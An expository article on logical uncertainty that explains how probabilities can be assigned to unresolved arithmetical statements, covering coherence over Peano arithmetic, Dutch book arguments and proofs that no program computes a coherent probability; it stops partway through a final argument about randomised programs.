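# Logical uncertainty in first-order theories: probabilities for unresolved mathematical statements

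## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical statement

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical or logical statement that comes from limited reasoning rather than missing observations. For example, someone who wonders whether a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes already has all the information that determines the answer, but still has to factor the number. By contrast, someone who wonders how a die landed under a cup has to look. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning, describes logical uncertainty as uncertainty about computations. Probability theory normally can't represent it because the theory assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes.

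Three statements will serve as running examples:

1. The $10^{100}$-th decimal digit of pi is 7.
2. There are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2.
3. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, is consistent: no proof from its axioms ends in 0 = 1.

It is easy to write a program that determines whether the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7. The program computes pi to increasing precision until the digit is certain, and it is guaranteed to stop. Nobody will ever run it, since $10^{100}$ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. PA also settles the question, because a full record of the computation is a proof in PA of the correct answer. Without that computation, most people would put the chance of a 7 at about 1/10. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that this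 figure has little justification. The digit is not random, and mathematicians have not even proved that pi is normal in base ten, which would imply that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run.

No such program is known for twin primes. A search for new pairs would run forever whether or not the conjecture is true, and if it is false, the search would give no sign that it had passed the last pair. Cherukupally (2026), in *An Equivalent form of Twin Prime Conjecture*, still lists the problem as open, and gives as the nearest results a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other and James Maynard's independent reduction of that bound to 600. Mathematicians are nonetheless far from neutral about the conjecture. MathWorld (2004) cites Hardy and Wright's view that the evidence appears to justify it, and Shanks's stronger view that the evidence is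 "overwhelming". Claimed proofs are weaker evidence than they look. Czelakowski, in *The Twin Primes Conjecture is True in the Standard Model*, announced one in a journal article that now carries a retraction notice. The conjecture can be written in the language of PA, as *Formalism 25* (2025) notes, but nobody knows whether PA proves it, refutes it or does neither.

A program that lists all the proofs in PA and stops if one ends in 0 = 1 would eventually find an inconsistency if there were one, but running it can never establish that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It does not refute its consistency either, unless it proves falsehoods about which computations halt. Set theory does prove that PA is consistent, so mathematicians have a proof of this statement even though they know that there is none in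 PA.

### Sentences, proofs and models

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and equality, and for the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if", "for every" and "there is". A sentence is a formula of this language with no variable left open. For example, "for every x there is a prime larger than x" is a sentence, but "x is prime" is not, because it leaves x open. In a first-order language, "for every" and "there is" range only over individuals, which here are numbers, and not over sets of individuals. A first-order theory is a set of sentences in such a language that contains every sentence provable from its members.

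A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The axioms of PA, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets them out, are seven elementary statements about successor, addition and multiplication, together with the induction scheme

$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall x\,[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x+1)] \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,\varphi(x).$$

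The scheme yields infinitely many axioms, one for every formula $\varphi$, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of them. It can therefore check whether an alleged proof is valid. It can also list all the theorems by going through every finite string of symbols and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. A theory whose theorems a program can list in this way is called effectively axiomatised.

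Being able to list a theory's theorems is not enough to decide whether a given sentence is one of them, because a sentence that has not appeared after a year may appear tomorrow or never. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. The lecture notes *Math 557 Oct 24* observe that a complete theory with computable axioms has a decidable set of theorems, because one can wait until either the sentence or its negation is listed. Some useful theories are of this kind, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and Tarski's theory of the real numbers, so anyone uncertain about a sentence in one of them knows a procedure that would settle it. PA is not complete. A sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes is called undecidable in that theory, and the standard example for PA is the statement that PA is consistent. Undecidability is relative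 to the theory, since any such sentence can be proved in a stronger theory, if only one that adds the sentence itself as an axiom.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which every sentence of the theory is true. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA, and an arithmetical sentence is simply "true" when it holds there. Proofs and models meet in the completeness theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* identifies as the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation: a theory proves exactly those sentences that are true in all of its models. (The name invites confusion. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rules of logic suffice to prove every logically valid formula; whether a particular set of axioms proves everything true in its intended model is another matter.)

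An undecidable sentence is true in some models of the theory and false in others. The consistency of PA is undecidable in PA, so some model of PA contains a "proof" of 0 = 1. This "proof" is an element of the model that satisfies the arithmetical formula defining such proofs. For each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on, PA proves that the number does not satisfy the formula, so the element must be larger than all of them. A model that contains such an element is non-standard.

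A completion of a theory is a consistent extension that settles every sentence of the language. Each completion of PA is the set of sentences true in some model of PA, and the one for the ordinary natural numbers is called true arithmetic. Uncertainty about an undecidable sentence can be treated as uncertainty about which completion is right. This does not work for the digit of pi, because every completion of PA agrees on it, so any probability distribution over completions assigns each possible value probability 0 or 1, never 1/10.

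### How much checking a sentence would take

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to classify arithmetical sentences by the unbounded quantifiers at their front. The quantifier in "There is a divisor of n smaller than n" is bounded, because only finitely many candidates have to be checked. A program can check any statement whose quantifiers are all bounded.

A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma-one") asserts that some number has a checkable property. "This program halts" is a Σ1 sentence, where the number encodes the finished run, and so is "PA proves 0 = 1". A search confirms a true Σ1 sentence in finite time but runs forever on a false one. Turing's halting problem is undecidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains, so no single program can separate all the true Σ1 sentences from the false ones.

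A Π1 ("pi-one") sentence states that every number has some checkable property, so one counterexample refutes it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1 because both primes must be smaller than the number, which bounds the search for them. The consistency of PA is also Π1, because it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) gives a less obvious example, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about a function of complex numbers but is equivalent to a Π1 sentence.

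A Π2 sentence asserts that for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime. *Computability Theory*, an encyclopedia article, describes a procedure that takes a number n and tries n + 1, n + 2 and so on until it finds a twin pair. The conjecture is true exactly if this procedure halts for every n, which no finite run could confirm or refute.

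The claim that a particular digit of pi is 7 is the lowest of the examples in the arithmetical hierarchy. One can phrase it as Σ1 ("some completed computation outputs 7") or as Π1 ("no completed computation outputs anything else"), so a search will settle it whether it is true or false.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, since it can exhibit the number and carry out the check, so it also refutes every false Π1 sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1, and Berarducci, Fornasiero and Hamkins (2021) point out in *Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?* that proving in set theory that it is undecidable in PA would prove the conjecture, because PA would refute it if it were false. This argument does not work for Π2 sentences such as the twin prime conjecture, so mathematicians could in principle learn that PA does not settle that conjecture without learning whether it is true.

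Berarducci and colleagues in fact build a sentence with just that combination. Let α be "PA is consistent", let β be "PA together with α is consistent", and let γ be the twin prime conjecture. Their sentence is

$$\alpha \rightarrow (\beta \wedge \gamma).$$

Set theory proves α and β, so in set theory the whole sentence is equivalent to γ. If PA proved the sentence, then PA together with α would prove β, its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. If PA refuted the sentence, it would prove α, which states PA's own consistency, because an implication is false only when its first half is true. The sentence is therefore undecidable in PA, and would remain so even if someone found a proof of the twin prime conjecture in PA. The three authors call it cheating to conclude from this that the twin prime conjecture is undecidable, because the sentence is an unnatural rewording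 and PA cannot prove that it is equivalent to the natural one. They also admit that they have no formal account of "natural". A reasoner who trusts set theory should give the rewording the same probability as the conjecture, even though PA will never settle the rewording and may still settle the conjecture.

Golshani (2026), in *A true $\Pi^0_1$ sentence independence of PA*, recounts the best-known example of undecidability in ordinary mathematics, Paris and Harrington's variant of the finite Ramsey theorem. It is a Π2 statement about patterns that large finite structures cannot avoid. Natural Π1 examples have been much harder to find. Saharon Shelah claimed one in the 1980s, but a later thesis found a gap in the argument. Golshani's own candidate concerns whether copies of two finite shapes can tile a certain grid without overlap. However, its construction starts from a Gödel-style undecidable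 sentence and encodes in the tiles a computation that halts exactly if that sentence is false, so the geometric statement inherits its undecidability from that sentence. Past examples therefore give little reason to expect that an open Π1 problem such as Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in PA.

### Why "unknown" is not enough

Every actual reasoner is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time and memory and must act before it could finish the relevant computations. Its choices often depend on differences among statements it has neither proved nor refuted, so sorting statements only into "proved", "refuted" and "unknown" is often not enough.

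Suppose an archive must choose between protecting its records with a cryptosystem and paying 200,000 dollars for a physical courier service. A break in the cryptosystem would cost it 10 million dollars. To minimize expected cost, the archive should use the cryptosystem if the probability of a break is below 2%, and the couriers if it is above. Widely used cryptosystems depend on there being no fast way to factor large numbers, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science. The word "unknown" describes the security of both a cipher that experts have attacked for forty years and one that an amateur devised last week, so the archive needs a probability to tell them apart.

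An eavesdropper on a pseudorandom generator is in a similar position. The generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. The seed fully determines the output, and a long enough stretch of output usually determines the seed. An omniscient observer who had seen that much output would predict the next bit with near certainty, but an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer does best to bet at even odds.

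An agent's uncertainty about a mathematical statement can be measured by the odds at which it would bet on the statement, but this does not by itself show that the odds are probabilities. The classical arguments that rational betting odds obey the probability calculus assume an agent that already sees all logical consequences, so they don't apply to an agent that is uncertain about a digit of pi.

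### Resolvable statements and mathematics at large

Alex Mennen, a contributor to the LessWrong discussions, thinks the term "logical uncertainty" is used for two different problems. The first concerns statements that we know how to check but lack the resources to check, such as a claim that a given huge number is a product of two primes or a claim about the first digit of Graham's number. The second concerns statements with no known checking procedure, such as the twin prime conjecture. Mennen reserves "logical uncertainty" for the first problem and calls the second "mathematical uncertainty", but "logical uncertainty" more commonly covers both.

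The word "known" is needed because, for any single sentence, there is a program that outputs its truth value, either the one that prints "true" or the one that prints "false". The digit of pi is different because people can point to a program and prove in advance that it will stop with the correct answer.

Mennen separates resolvable statements from undecidable ones because they raise different problems for probability theory. The laws of probability immediately require a resolvable statement to have probability 0 or 1, but the agent does not know which. For undecidable statements, one can imagine a probability distribution over completions of the theory and reason about it in the ordinary way. Mennen concedes that this approach soon becomes inadequate, because much of the evidence for a general conjecture consists of checked instances, and each instance is itself resolvable.

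He goes further and suggests that only the resolvable kind has practical use. Physics appears to be computable, so a practical question that depends on unknown mathematics should reduce to some computation, however long. In his cryptosystem example, it may be undecidable in the usual axiom systems whether an efficient attack exists for keys of unlimited size. But the archive cares about whether an attack program below a certain length breaks keys of the size now in use, which is a finite question that an extremely long search would answer.

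A reply to this in the same discussion gives the example of a program that counts the orderings of 100 objects one by one. The program will never finish in practice, while someone who knows that n objects always have n! orderings gets the count immediately. This general law covers all numbers and has no obvious checking procedure, yet it answers a finite question that the program could not. Mennen answers that every particular instance was already resolvable by counting. That is correct, but most of the reply's argument still holds, because a bounded agent can reach many finite facts only through general ones. It therefore needs some way to weigh general statements it has not proved, even if every bet it settles is about a finite one. Mennen accepts that the agent may need to judge how likely a general claim is to be true, and doubts only that this judgement has to be a probability.

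Σ1 sentences, such as "this program halts", are a borderline case. If such a sentence is true, PA proves it, so uncertainty about its truth is uncertainty about whether a proof exists, which seems resolvable. If it is false, PA may be unable to refute it. For example, if PA is consistent, "PA proves 0 = 1" is false, but PA cannot refute it. Mennen therefore leaves Σ1 sentences in general outside his narrower class, though he grants that the term could be defined to include them. In a bet on whether a program halts, the side that says it halts can win by waiting, but the other side may never be able to collect, even if it is right.

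## Coherent probabilities over the sentences of a theory

An agent that bets on mathematical statements could quote any odds it likes. The classical theory restricts those odds with two rules about what a first-order theory proves. Let $T$ be a consistent theory such as PA, and let $P$ assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of its language. $P$ is a coherent probability over $T$ if

1. $P(A) = 1$ whenever $T$ proves $A$, and
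2. $P(A \vee B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever $T$ proves that $A$ and $B$ are not both true.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, use this definition. Other authors replace the second rule with a splitting rule, which divides the probability of $A$ between the case where $B$ holds and the case where it does not:

$$P(A) = P(A \wedge B) + P(A \wedge \neg B).$$

Accounts of the definition's origin differ. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit Rudolf Carnap with starting the programme of assigning probabilities to formal sentences, for a language without quantifiers. They credit Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, with extending it to full first-order languages, and describe Jerzy Łoś's version as a later variant. Garrabrant and colleagues instead trace the subject to a paper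 Łoś published in 1955. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss developed Gaifman's ideas further in 1966, and Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, Scott and Krauss with giving probability a counterpart of model theory.

### What follows from the two rules

$A$ and $\neg A$ exclude each other, and $T$ proves that one of them is true, so $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$. A sentence that $T$ refutes therefore has probability 0.

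Suppose now that $T$ proves $A \rightarrow B$. Then $A$ and $\neg B$ exclude each other, so the second rule gives

$$P(A \vee \neg B) = P(A) + P(\neg B) = P(A) + 1 - P(B).$$

The left side is at most 1, so $P(A) \le P(B)$, and a consequence is always at least as probable as its premise. If $T$ proves that $A$ and $B$ are equivalent, each is a consequence of the other, so $P(A) = P(B)$. A general statement implies each of its instances, so it can't be more probable than any of them, as *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) notes.

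The splitting rule follows too, because $A$ is equivalent to $(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge \neg B)$, and the two halves exclude each other. In the other direction, readers commenting on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to a paper on probability and self-reference, tried to show that the splitting rule gives "A and B" the same probability as "B and A". They failed, and concluded that a separate rule has to make the probabilities of equivalent sentences equal.

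The splitting rule does not guarantee that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, even when theorems get 1 and refutable sentences get 0. For a counterexample, let $A$ and $B$ be different sentences that are not themselves conjunctions, and take two coherent probabilities that disagree about $A \wedge B$. Give every sentence whose leftmost conjunct is $A$ its value under the first, and every other sentence its value under the second. Theorems still get 1 and refutable sentences 0, and the splitting rule holds because adding a conjunct to the right of a sentence does not change its leftmost conjunct. But $A \wedge B$ takes its value from the first probability and $B \wedge A$ from the second, so these equivalent sentences get different values. Yuan uses the splitting rule and lists the equality of equivalent sentences as a separate condition.

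### A measure over completions

Consider a small theory whose language has equality and one predicate F, and whose only axiom states that exactly two things exist. It has three completions, in which neither thing is F, exactly one is, or both are. Let $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the sentences that express these possibilities. Adding any one of them to the theory settles every other sentence, since all the remaining models are isomorphic.

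Let $P$ be coherent over this theory, and let $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the probabilities of the three sentences. They add up to 1. For any sentence $A$,

$$P(A) = P(A \wedge E_0) + P(A \wedge E_1) + P(A \wedge E_2).$$

If $E_1$ implies $A$, then $A \wedge E_1$ is equivalent to $E_1$ and contributes $w_1$. Otherwise, $E_1$ implies $\neg A$, and the term contributes 0. The same holds for the other two terms, so $P(A)$ is the total weight of the completions that contain $A$. "Something is F" has probability $w_1 + w_2$, and "everything is F" has probability $w_2$.

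Coherence does not determine the weights. An analogy with two tosses of a fair coin suggests weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while treating the completions equally gives 1/3 each, and both assignments are coherent. Coherence does rule out a probability of 0.2 for "something is F" together with 0.7 for "everything is F", because $w_1$ would have to be −0.5. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) works out in general when probabilities for some sentences can be extended to all of them.

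By Gaifman's representation theorem, a coherent probability over any first-order theory $T$ is the same thing as a probability measure over the completions of $T$, where $P(A)$ is the measure of the set of completions that contain $A$. It is easy to show that any measure over completions yields a coherent probability, because every completion contains all the theorems of $T$ and no completion contains two sentences that exclude each other. In particular, a measure that gives a single completion weight 1 yields a coherent probability that assigns every sentence 0 or 1.

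The other direction is harder because PA has infinitely many completions and no single sentence added to PA determines one of them. If adding a sentence to PA gives a consistent theory, that theory is still effectively axiomatised and so still incomplete. We therefore cannot read off weights like $w_1$. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start instead from sets of completions. Let $[A]$ be the set of completions that contain $A$, with weight $P(A)$. The second rule ensures that if two of these sets do not overlap, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights.

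A measure must also satisfy a condition on infinite sequences. If each of the sets $[A_1], [A_2], [A_3], \dots$ lies inside the one before, and no completion belongs to all of them, then their weights must tend to 0. This holds by compactness: if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, so does the whole set. (By the completeness theorem, a set without a model proves a contradiction, and a proof uses only finitely many premises.) Since no completion contains every $A_n$, the theory $T$ together with all of them has no model, so $T$ refutes some finite conjunction $A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n$. The sets are nested, so this conjunction is equivalent to $A_n$, and $P(A_n) = 0$. The weights therefore reach 0 after finitely many steps. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, then extends the weights to all the sets that a measure has to cover.

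The *Walkthrough* describes another proof, which draws a completion at random. The procedure goes through a list of all the sentences in order, skipping any that the theory built so far settles. At each remaining sentence $A$, it adds $A$ with its conditional probability given the earlier additions, and otherwise adds $\neg A$. The result is a completion, and the chance that it contains a given sentence equals that sentence's probability under $P$.

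Many statements of the theorem, including Yuan's, are phrased in terms of models rather than completions. A commenter on the *Walkthrough* points out that there are too many models to form a set. Mercier and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping together all models that satisfy the same sentences, which gives one group for each completion.

For PA, two of the sentences from the earlier twin prime example give a coarse picture of such a measure. Let α again be "PA is consistent" and β "PA together with α is consistent". PA proves that β implies α, so each completion of PA contains both sentences, α but not β, or neither. A probability that is coherent over PA might give these three kinds of completion weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. An agent that comes to accept α discards the third kind and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of β from 0.90 to 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. Coherence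 over set theory would instead require both sentences to have probability 1 from the start, because set theory proves them.

### The betting argument

The usual argument that degrees of belief should be coherent goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Let a ticket on $A$ be a contract that pays 1 if $A$ is true and nothing otherwise. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, with a tacit premise about packages written in, runs as follows:

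1. An agent whose degree of belief in $A$ is $q$ regards $q$ as a fair price for a ticket on $A$, and is willing to buy or sell at that price.
2. An agent that is willing to make each of several trades is willing to make them all together.
3. If the agent's prices are incoherent, a bookmaker can assemble a package of trades on which the agent loses in every possible case. Such a package is a Dutch book.
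4. Degrees of belief that expose an agent to a sure loss are irrational.

The Dutch book argument concludes that an agent's degrees of belief ought to be coherent. Its third premise is a theorem that if degrees of belief are incoherent, some set of bets priced by them guarantees a loss. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) illustrates this with Alan, who believes to degree 0.6 that all whales are mammals and to degree 0.5 that not all are. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each claim, for 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1 and the other pays nothing, so Alan loses 0.10 whether or not all whales are mammals.

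An agent that prices equivalent sentences differently suffers the same loss. Let $A$ be the Riemann hypothesis and $B$ the equivalent Π1 sentence about whole numbers. If the agent prices $A$ at 0.60 and $B$ at 0.50, the bookmaker sells it a ticket on $A$ and buys one on $B$ from it.

| Case | Agent's gain on A, bought for 0.60 | Agent's gain on B, sold for 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
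| Both false | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The argument supports coherence only if coherent agents avoid such guaranteed losses, as John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they do. The representation theorem shows why. A sentence's coherent price is the probability that a completion drawn from the measure contains it, so a ticket on the sentence pays back its price on average. Any finite package of trades at those prices therefore has an average gain of 0 and cannot lose in every completion.

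This protection depends on which sentences the first rule covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F, then something has F". This sentence is true in every model, but it is not a tautology of propositional logic, which ignores quantifiers. An agent that gave probability 1 only to propositional tautologies could bet against the sentence and be certain to lose.

The premises about the agent's behaviour hold only under idealised conditions. A person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but not both. An agent can also refuse to bet, or may meet a bookmaker who takes the losing side of the same package, in which case the incoherent agent is sure to gain. Defenders of the argument reply that the loss only illustrates a fault in the agent's valuations, since the agent regards each trade as fair although the trades together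 cannot be. The Encyclopedia accepts a version of this reply for agents that value bets by their expected return, but doubts that the fault is always irrational.

### A proof the agent has not found

Alan can see the fault in his case, because a claim and its negation obviously can't both be true. If the agent that prices the Riemann hypothesis doesn't know of the equivalence, it has to allow for two more cases. It gains 0.90 from the package if $A$ is true and $B$ false, and loses 1.10 if $A$ is false and $B$ true. By the agent's own prices, the package has an average gain of 0. Only the proof of equivalence rules out these two cases and makes a loss certain.

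"In every possible case" therefore means "in every completion of the theory", and an agent that knew which combinations of sentences occur in no completion would know all the theorems. The betting argument assumes logical omniscience in its list of cases, so it does not show that a bounded agent should be logically omniscient.

Someone who has watched the end of a race can take money from anyone who has not, and nobody considers the losers irrational. A Dutch book differs in that the bookmaker needs only logic and the agent's prices, not an observation that the agent lacks. But this difference doesn't help an agent with limited time. The bookmaker has done a computation that the agent has not, and the agent may have no way to tell which of countless possible computations would expose its prices. The Encyclopedia cites Kennedy and Chihara's observation that even an agent forced to bet may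 be safe if the book against it requires a very complicated logical truth. It also gives the example of someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes this person to a sure loss, yet confidence of 1/2 reflects the evidence better than a blind choice of 0 or 1.

The Dutch book argument still does not justify full coherence if only some sure losses count. If only losses the agent can foresee count, it may give a positive probability to a falsehood it has not recognised. If only losses that some mechanical procedure can identify count, the argument no longer covers all logical truths, because no such procedure separates them from other sentences. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, a post on applying the argument to mathematics, considers a bookmaker as ignorant as the agent. Such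 a bookmaker can enforce coherence only with respect to the relations the agent has already proved, which is one of several weaker standards for bounded reasoners.

The same post raises a second difficulty: a bet on an open conjecture may never pay out. Suppose that a ticket pays only once somebody proves the sentence on it, and that an agent prices $A$ and $\neg A$ at 0.30 each and "A or not A" at 1. The standard book has the agent buy the last ticket for 1 and sell the other two for 0.60. The ticket on "A or not A" pays 1 immediately, while the agent owes 1 only if someone proves or refutes $A$. If nobody ever does, it keeps the 0.60. The opposite mistake is still costly, since an agent that buys both tickets for 1.10, as Alan did, can never get back more than 1. So for sentences that exclude each other the argument now supports only

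$$P(A) + P(B) \le P(A \vee B).$$

Equivalent sentences must still have equal probabilities after this change. A proof of either yields a proof of the other, so both tickets pay or neither does, and the agent in the table loses 0.10 even if nobody ever settles the Riemann hypothesis.

Coherence is most demanding when the theory settles the statement, because it then requires certainty. A coherent probability over PA allows uncertainty about sentences that are undecidable in PA, but not about the $10^{100}$-th digit of pi, on which all completions of PA agree. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent probability as the state of a reasoner that has thought forever, and no computer program can calculate one over PA.

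If an agent prices a ticket on each of the ten possible values of the digit at 0.10, the prices add up to 1 and the agent can see nothing wrong with them. They are still incoherent, because a bookmaker who knew the digit could buy the winning ticket for 0.10 and collect 1, although nobody will ever be able to do this. If the agent tried to make its prices coherent by assigning probability 1 to one digit, it would succeed only if it guessed correctly. If it guessed wrong, it would lose 1 on the winning ticket instead of 0.90.

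## What no effective axiomatisation or computable probability can do

No program computes a coherent probability over PA, however long it runs. This follows from J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which every consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that extends PA leaves at least one sentence undecidable.

Gödel's original 1931 version requires, beyond consistency, that the theory never prove "some number has F" while refuting F for each particular number. A consistent theory can violate this requirement. For example, PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1 and also refutes this for each particular number. Rosser's version covers such theories. This matters for probabilities because a coherent probability may put all its weight on completions that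 contain falsehoods of this kind.

### A program that contradicts its own prediction

The proof uses the fact that a program can refer to its own text. Let T be a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that extends PA. Let D be a program that lists the theorems of T until it finds either "D outputs 1" or its negation. D outputs 0 if it finds the sentence and 1 if it finds the negation.

1. Suppose T proves "D outputs 1". Then D finds this theorem and outputs 0. PA can check this finite computation, so PA proves that D outputs 0 and not 1. T therefore refutes "D outputs 1" as well, and is inconsistent.
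2. Suppose T refutes "D outputs 1". Then D finds the negation and outputs 1. PA proves this too, and T is again inconsistent.

Since T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the Σ1 sentence "D outputs 1", which is false because D runs forever.

A small change to D proves the stronger result that no completion of PA is computable. Call a program a separator for T if it always halts, returns "yes" on every theorem of T and returns "no" on every sentence that T refutes. It may return either answer on sentences that T leaves undecided. Suppose PA has a separator, and let D run it on "D outputs 1", then output 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". D now halts, and PA proves what it outputs, so the separator's answer was wrong. This is a contradiction, so PA has no separator. A program that decided membership in a completion of PA would be a separator for PA, so no such program exists.

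### Truth and second-order arithmetic

Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem is about one particular completion, true arithmetic. Logicians code each sentence as a number, so that a formula of arithmetic can define a set of sentences. The theorems of PA have such a formula ("some number codes a proof of x"). Tarski proved that the true sentences do not. If a formula True(x) defined them, a self-referential construction would yield a sentence $L$ for which PA proves

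$$L \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner L \urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner L \urcorner$ is the code of $L$. Then $L$ would be true exactly if it were not true. Each single level of the arithmetical hierarchy does have a formula that defines truth for the sentences of that level, but no formula works for all levels at once.

It is tempting to blame these results on first-order logic, which cannot exclude non-standard models. Second-order arithmetic does exclude them. It replaces the induction scheme with a single axiom about all sets of numbers:

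$$\forall X\,\bigl[\,0 \in X \wedge \forall x\,(x \in X \rightarrow x+1 \in X) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(x \in X)\,\bigr].$$

In a non-standard model, the ordinary numbers form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not every element of the model, so the second-order induction axiom is false there. The remaining models are all isomorphic, so each arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in all of them.

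But no effective proof system proves exactly the sentences that are true in all of these models. If one did, a program could decide whether any arithmetical sentence is true by searching for a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Truth in arithmetic would then be computable and hence definable, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. Second-order logic has sound proof rules, but they are incomplete. With those rules, second-order arithmetic is another effectively axiomatised theory, and Rosser's theorem applies to it. If we read it instead as a first-order theory about two kinds of objects, numbers and sets, it again has non-standard models.

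Second-order logic therefore does not make coherent probabilities easier to find. If coherence requires probability 1 for every sentence that is true in all second-order models, every arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If coherence requires probability 1 only for what the proof rules establish, the problem is the same as for PA.

### Why no program computes a coherent probability

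A probability may be an irrational number, which no program can print in full. A program computes $P$ if, given a sentence $A$ and a number $n$, it returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of $P(A)$. Suppose that some program computes a coherent probability over PA in this sense. A second program could then use it as follows:

1. List all the sentences of the language as $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ and let $B$ be the sentence 0 = 0, which has probability 1.
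2. Take the next sentence $A$ on the list. By the splitting rule, $P(B) = P(B \wedge A) + P(B \wedge \neg A)$. Since $P(B)$ is positive, at least one of the two terms is positive.
3. Compute both terms to greater and greater precision until one of the fractions is larger than its own margin of error. The corresponding term must then be positive.
4. Add $A$ or $\neg A$ to $B$ accordingly, and return to step 2.

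Step 3 always ends, because a positive number eventually exceeds a shrinking margin of error. For example, if the two terms are 0.002 and 0.7, a margin of 0.25 is small enough to show that the second is positive. The program doesn't need to determine whether the first term is exactly 0, which it could not do from approximations alone.

Let $C$ be the set of sentences that the program adds. For every sentence, $C$ contains either the sentence or its negation. The program keeps only conjunctions with positive probability, and any conjunction that PA refutes has probability 0, so PA cannot refute any finite part of $C$. $C$ is therefore a completion of PA. It is also computable, since running the program for $n$ rounds determines whether $C$ contains $A_n$. But PA has no computable completion, so no program computes a coherent probability over PA.

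Mercier and colleagues use a version of this argument. They also suggest a quicker explanation, that computing a probability which gives every theorem 1 requires recognising theorems, and no program can recognise them all. This is not enough by itself, because an undecidable sentence may also have probability 1, so the sentences with probability 1 need not be exactly the theorems. In the completion $C$, for instance, half of all undecidable sentences have probability 1.

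The separator gives a second proof, which assumes much less than coherence. Suppose a computable assignment gave every theorem more than 2/3 and every refutable sentence less than 1/3. A program that computed each value to within 1/6 and answered "yes" if the result exceeded 1/2 would be a separator. No computable separator exists, so every computable assignment gives some theorem at most 2/3 or some refutable sentence at least 1/3. The proof constructs an example, a sentence about the output of a halting program D that does little more than calculate the assignment's value for that sentence and then do the opposite. A finite computation settles this sentence, as it does the question about the digit of pi. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post on how probabilities change as a reasoner learns theorems, uses the same fact to show that a selective choice of theorems can push a probability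 very far.

Both proofs apply to every consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that extends PA, including set theory. They do not apply to Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which is complete and decidable, so a program can assign probability 1 to its theorems and 0 to all other sentences.

### One-sided bounds and coin flips

If a program can approximate a coherent probability $P$ from below, printing better and better lower bounds for each $P(A)$ without stating how far they are from the true value, then $P$ is already computable. Since $P(A) = 1 - P(\neg A)$, a lower bound for $P(\neg A)$ gives an upper bound for $P(A)$. If the program has printed 0.58 as a lower bound for $P(A)$ and 0.41 for $P(\neg A)$, then $P(A)$ lies between 0.58 and 0.59. The two sequences of lower bounds approach values that add up to 1, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds for $P(A)$ shrinks to 0,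 and one can wait until it is as small as required. The same reasoning applies to approximation from above. Lower bounds therefore help only if the values of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1. For example, let a sentence have the value 1 if PA proves it and 0 otherwise. A program can approach these values from below by listing theorems, but an undecidable sentence and its negation both get 0.

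Even a program that flips coins has probability 0 of producing a completion of PA, as Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. To see why, suppose a program succeeded with positive probability $s$, perhaps producing different completions on different runs.

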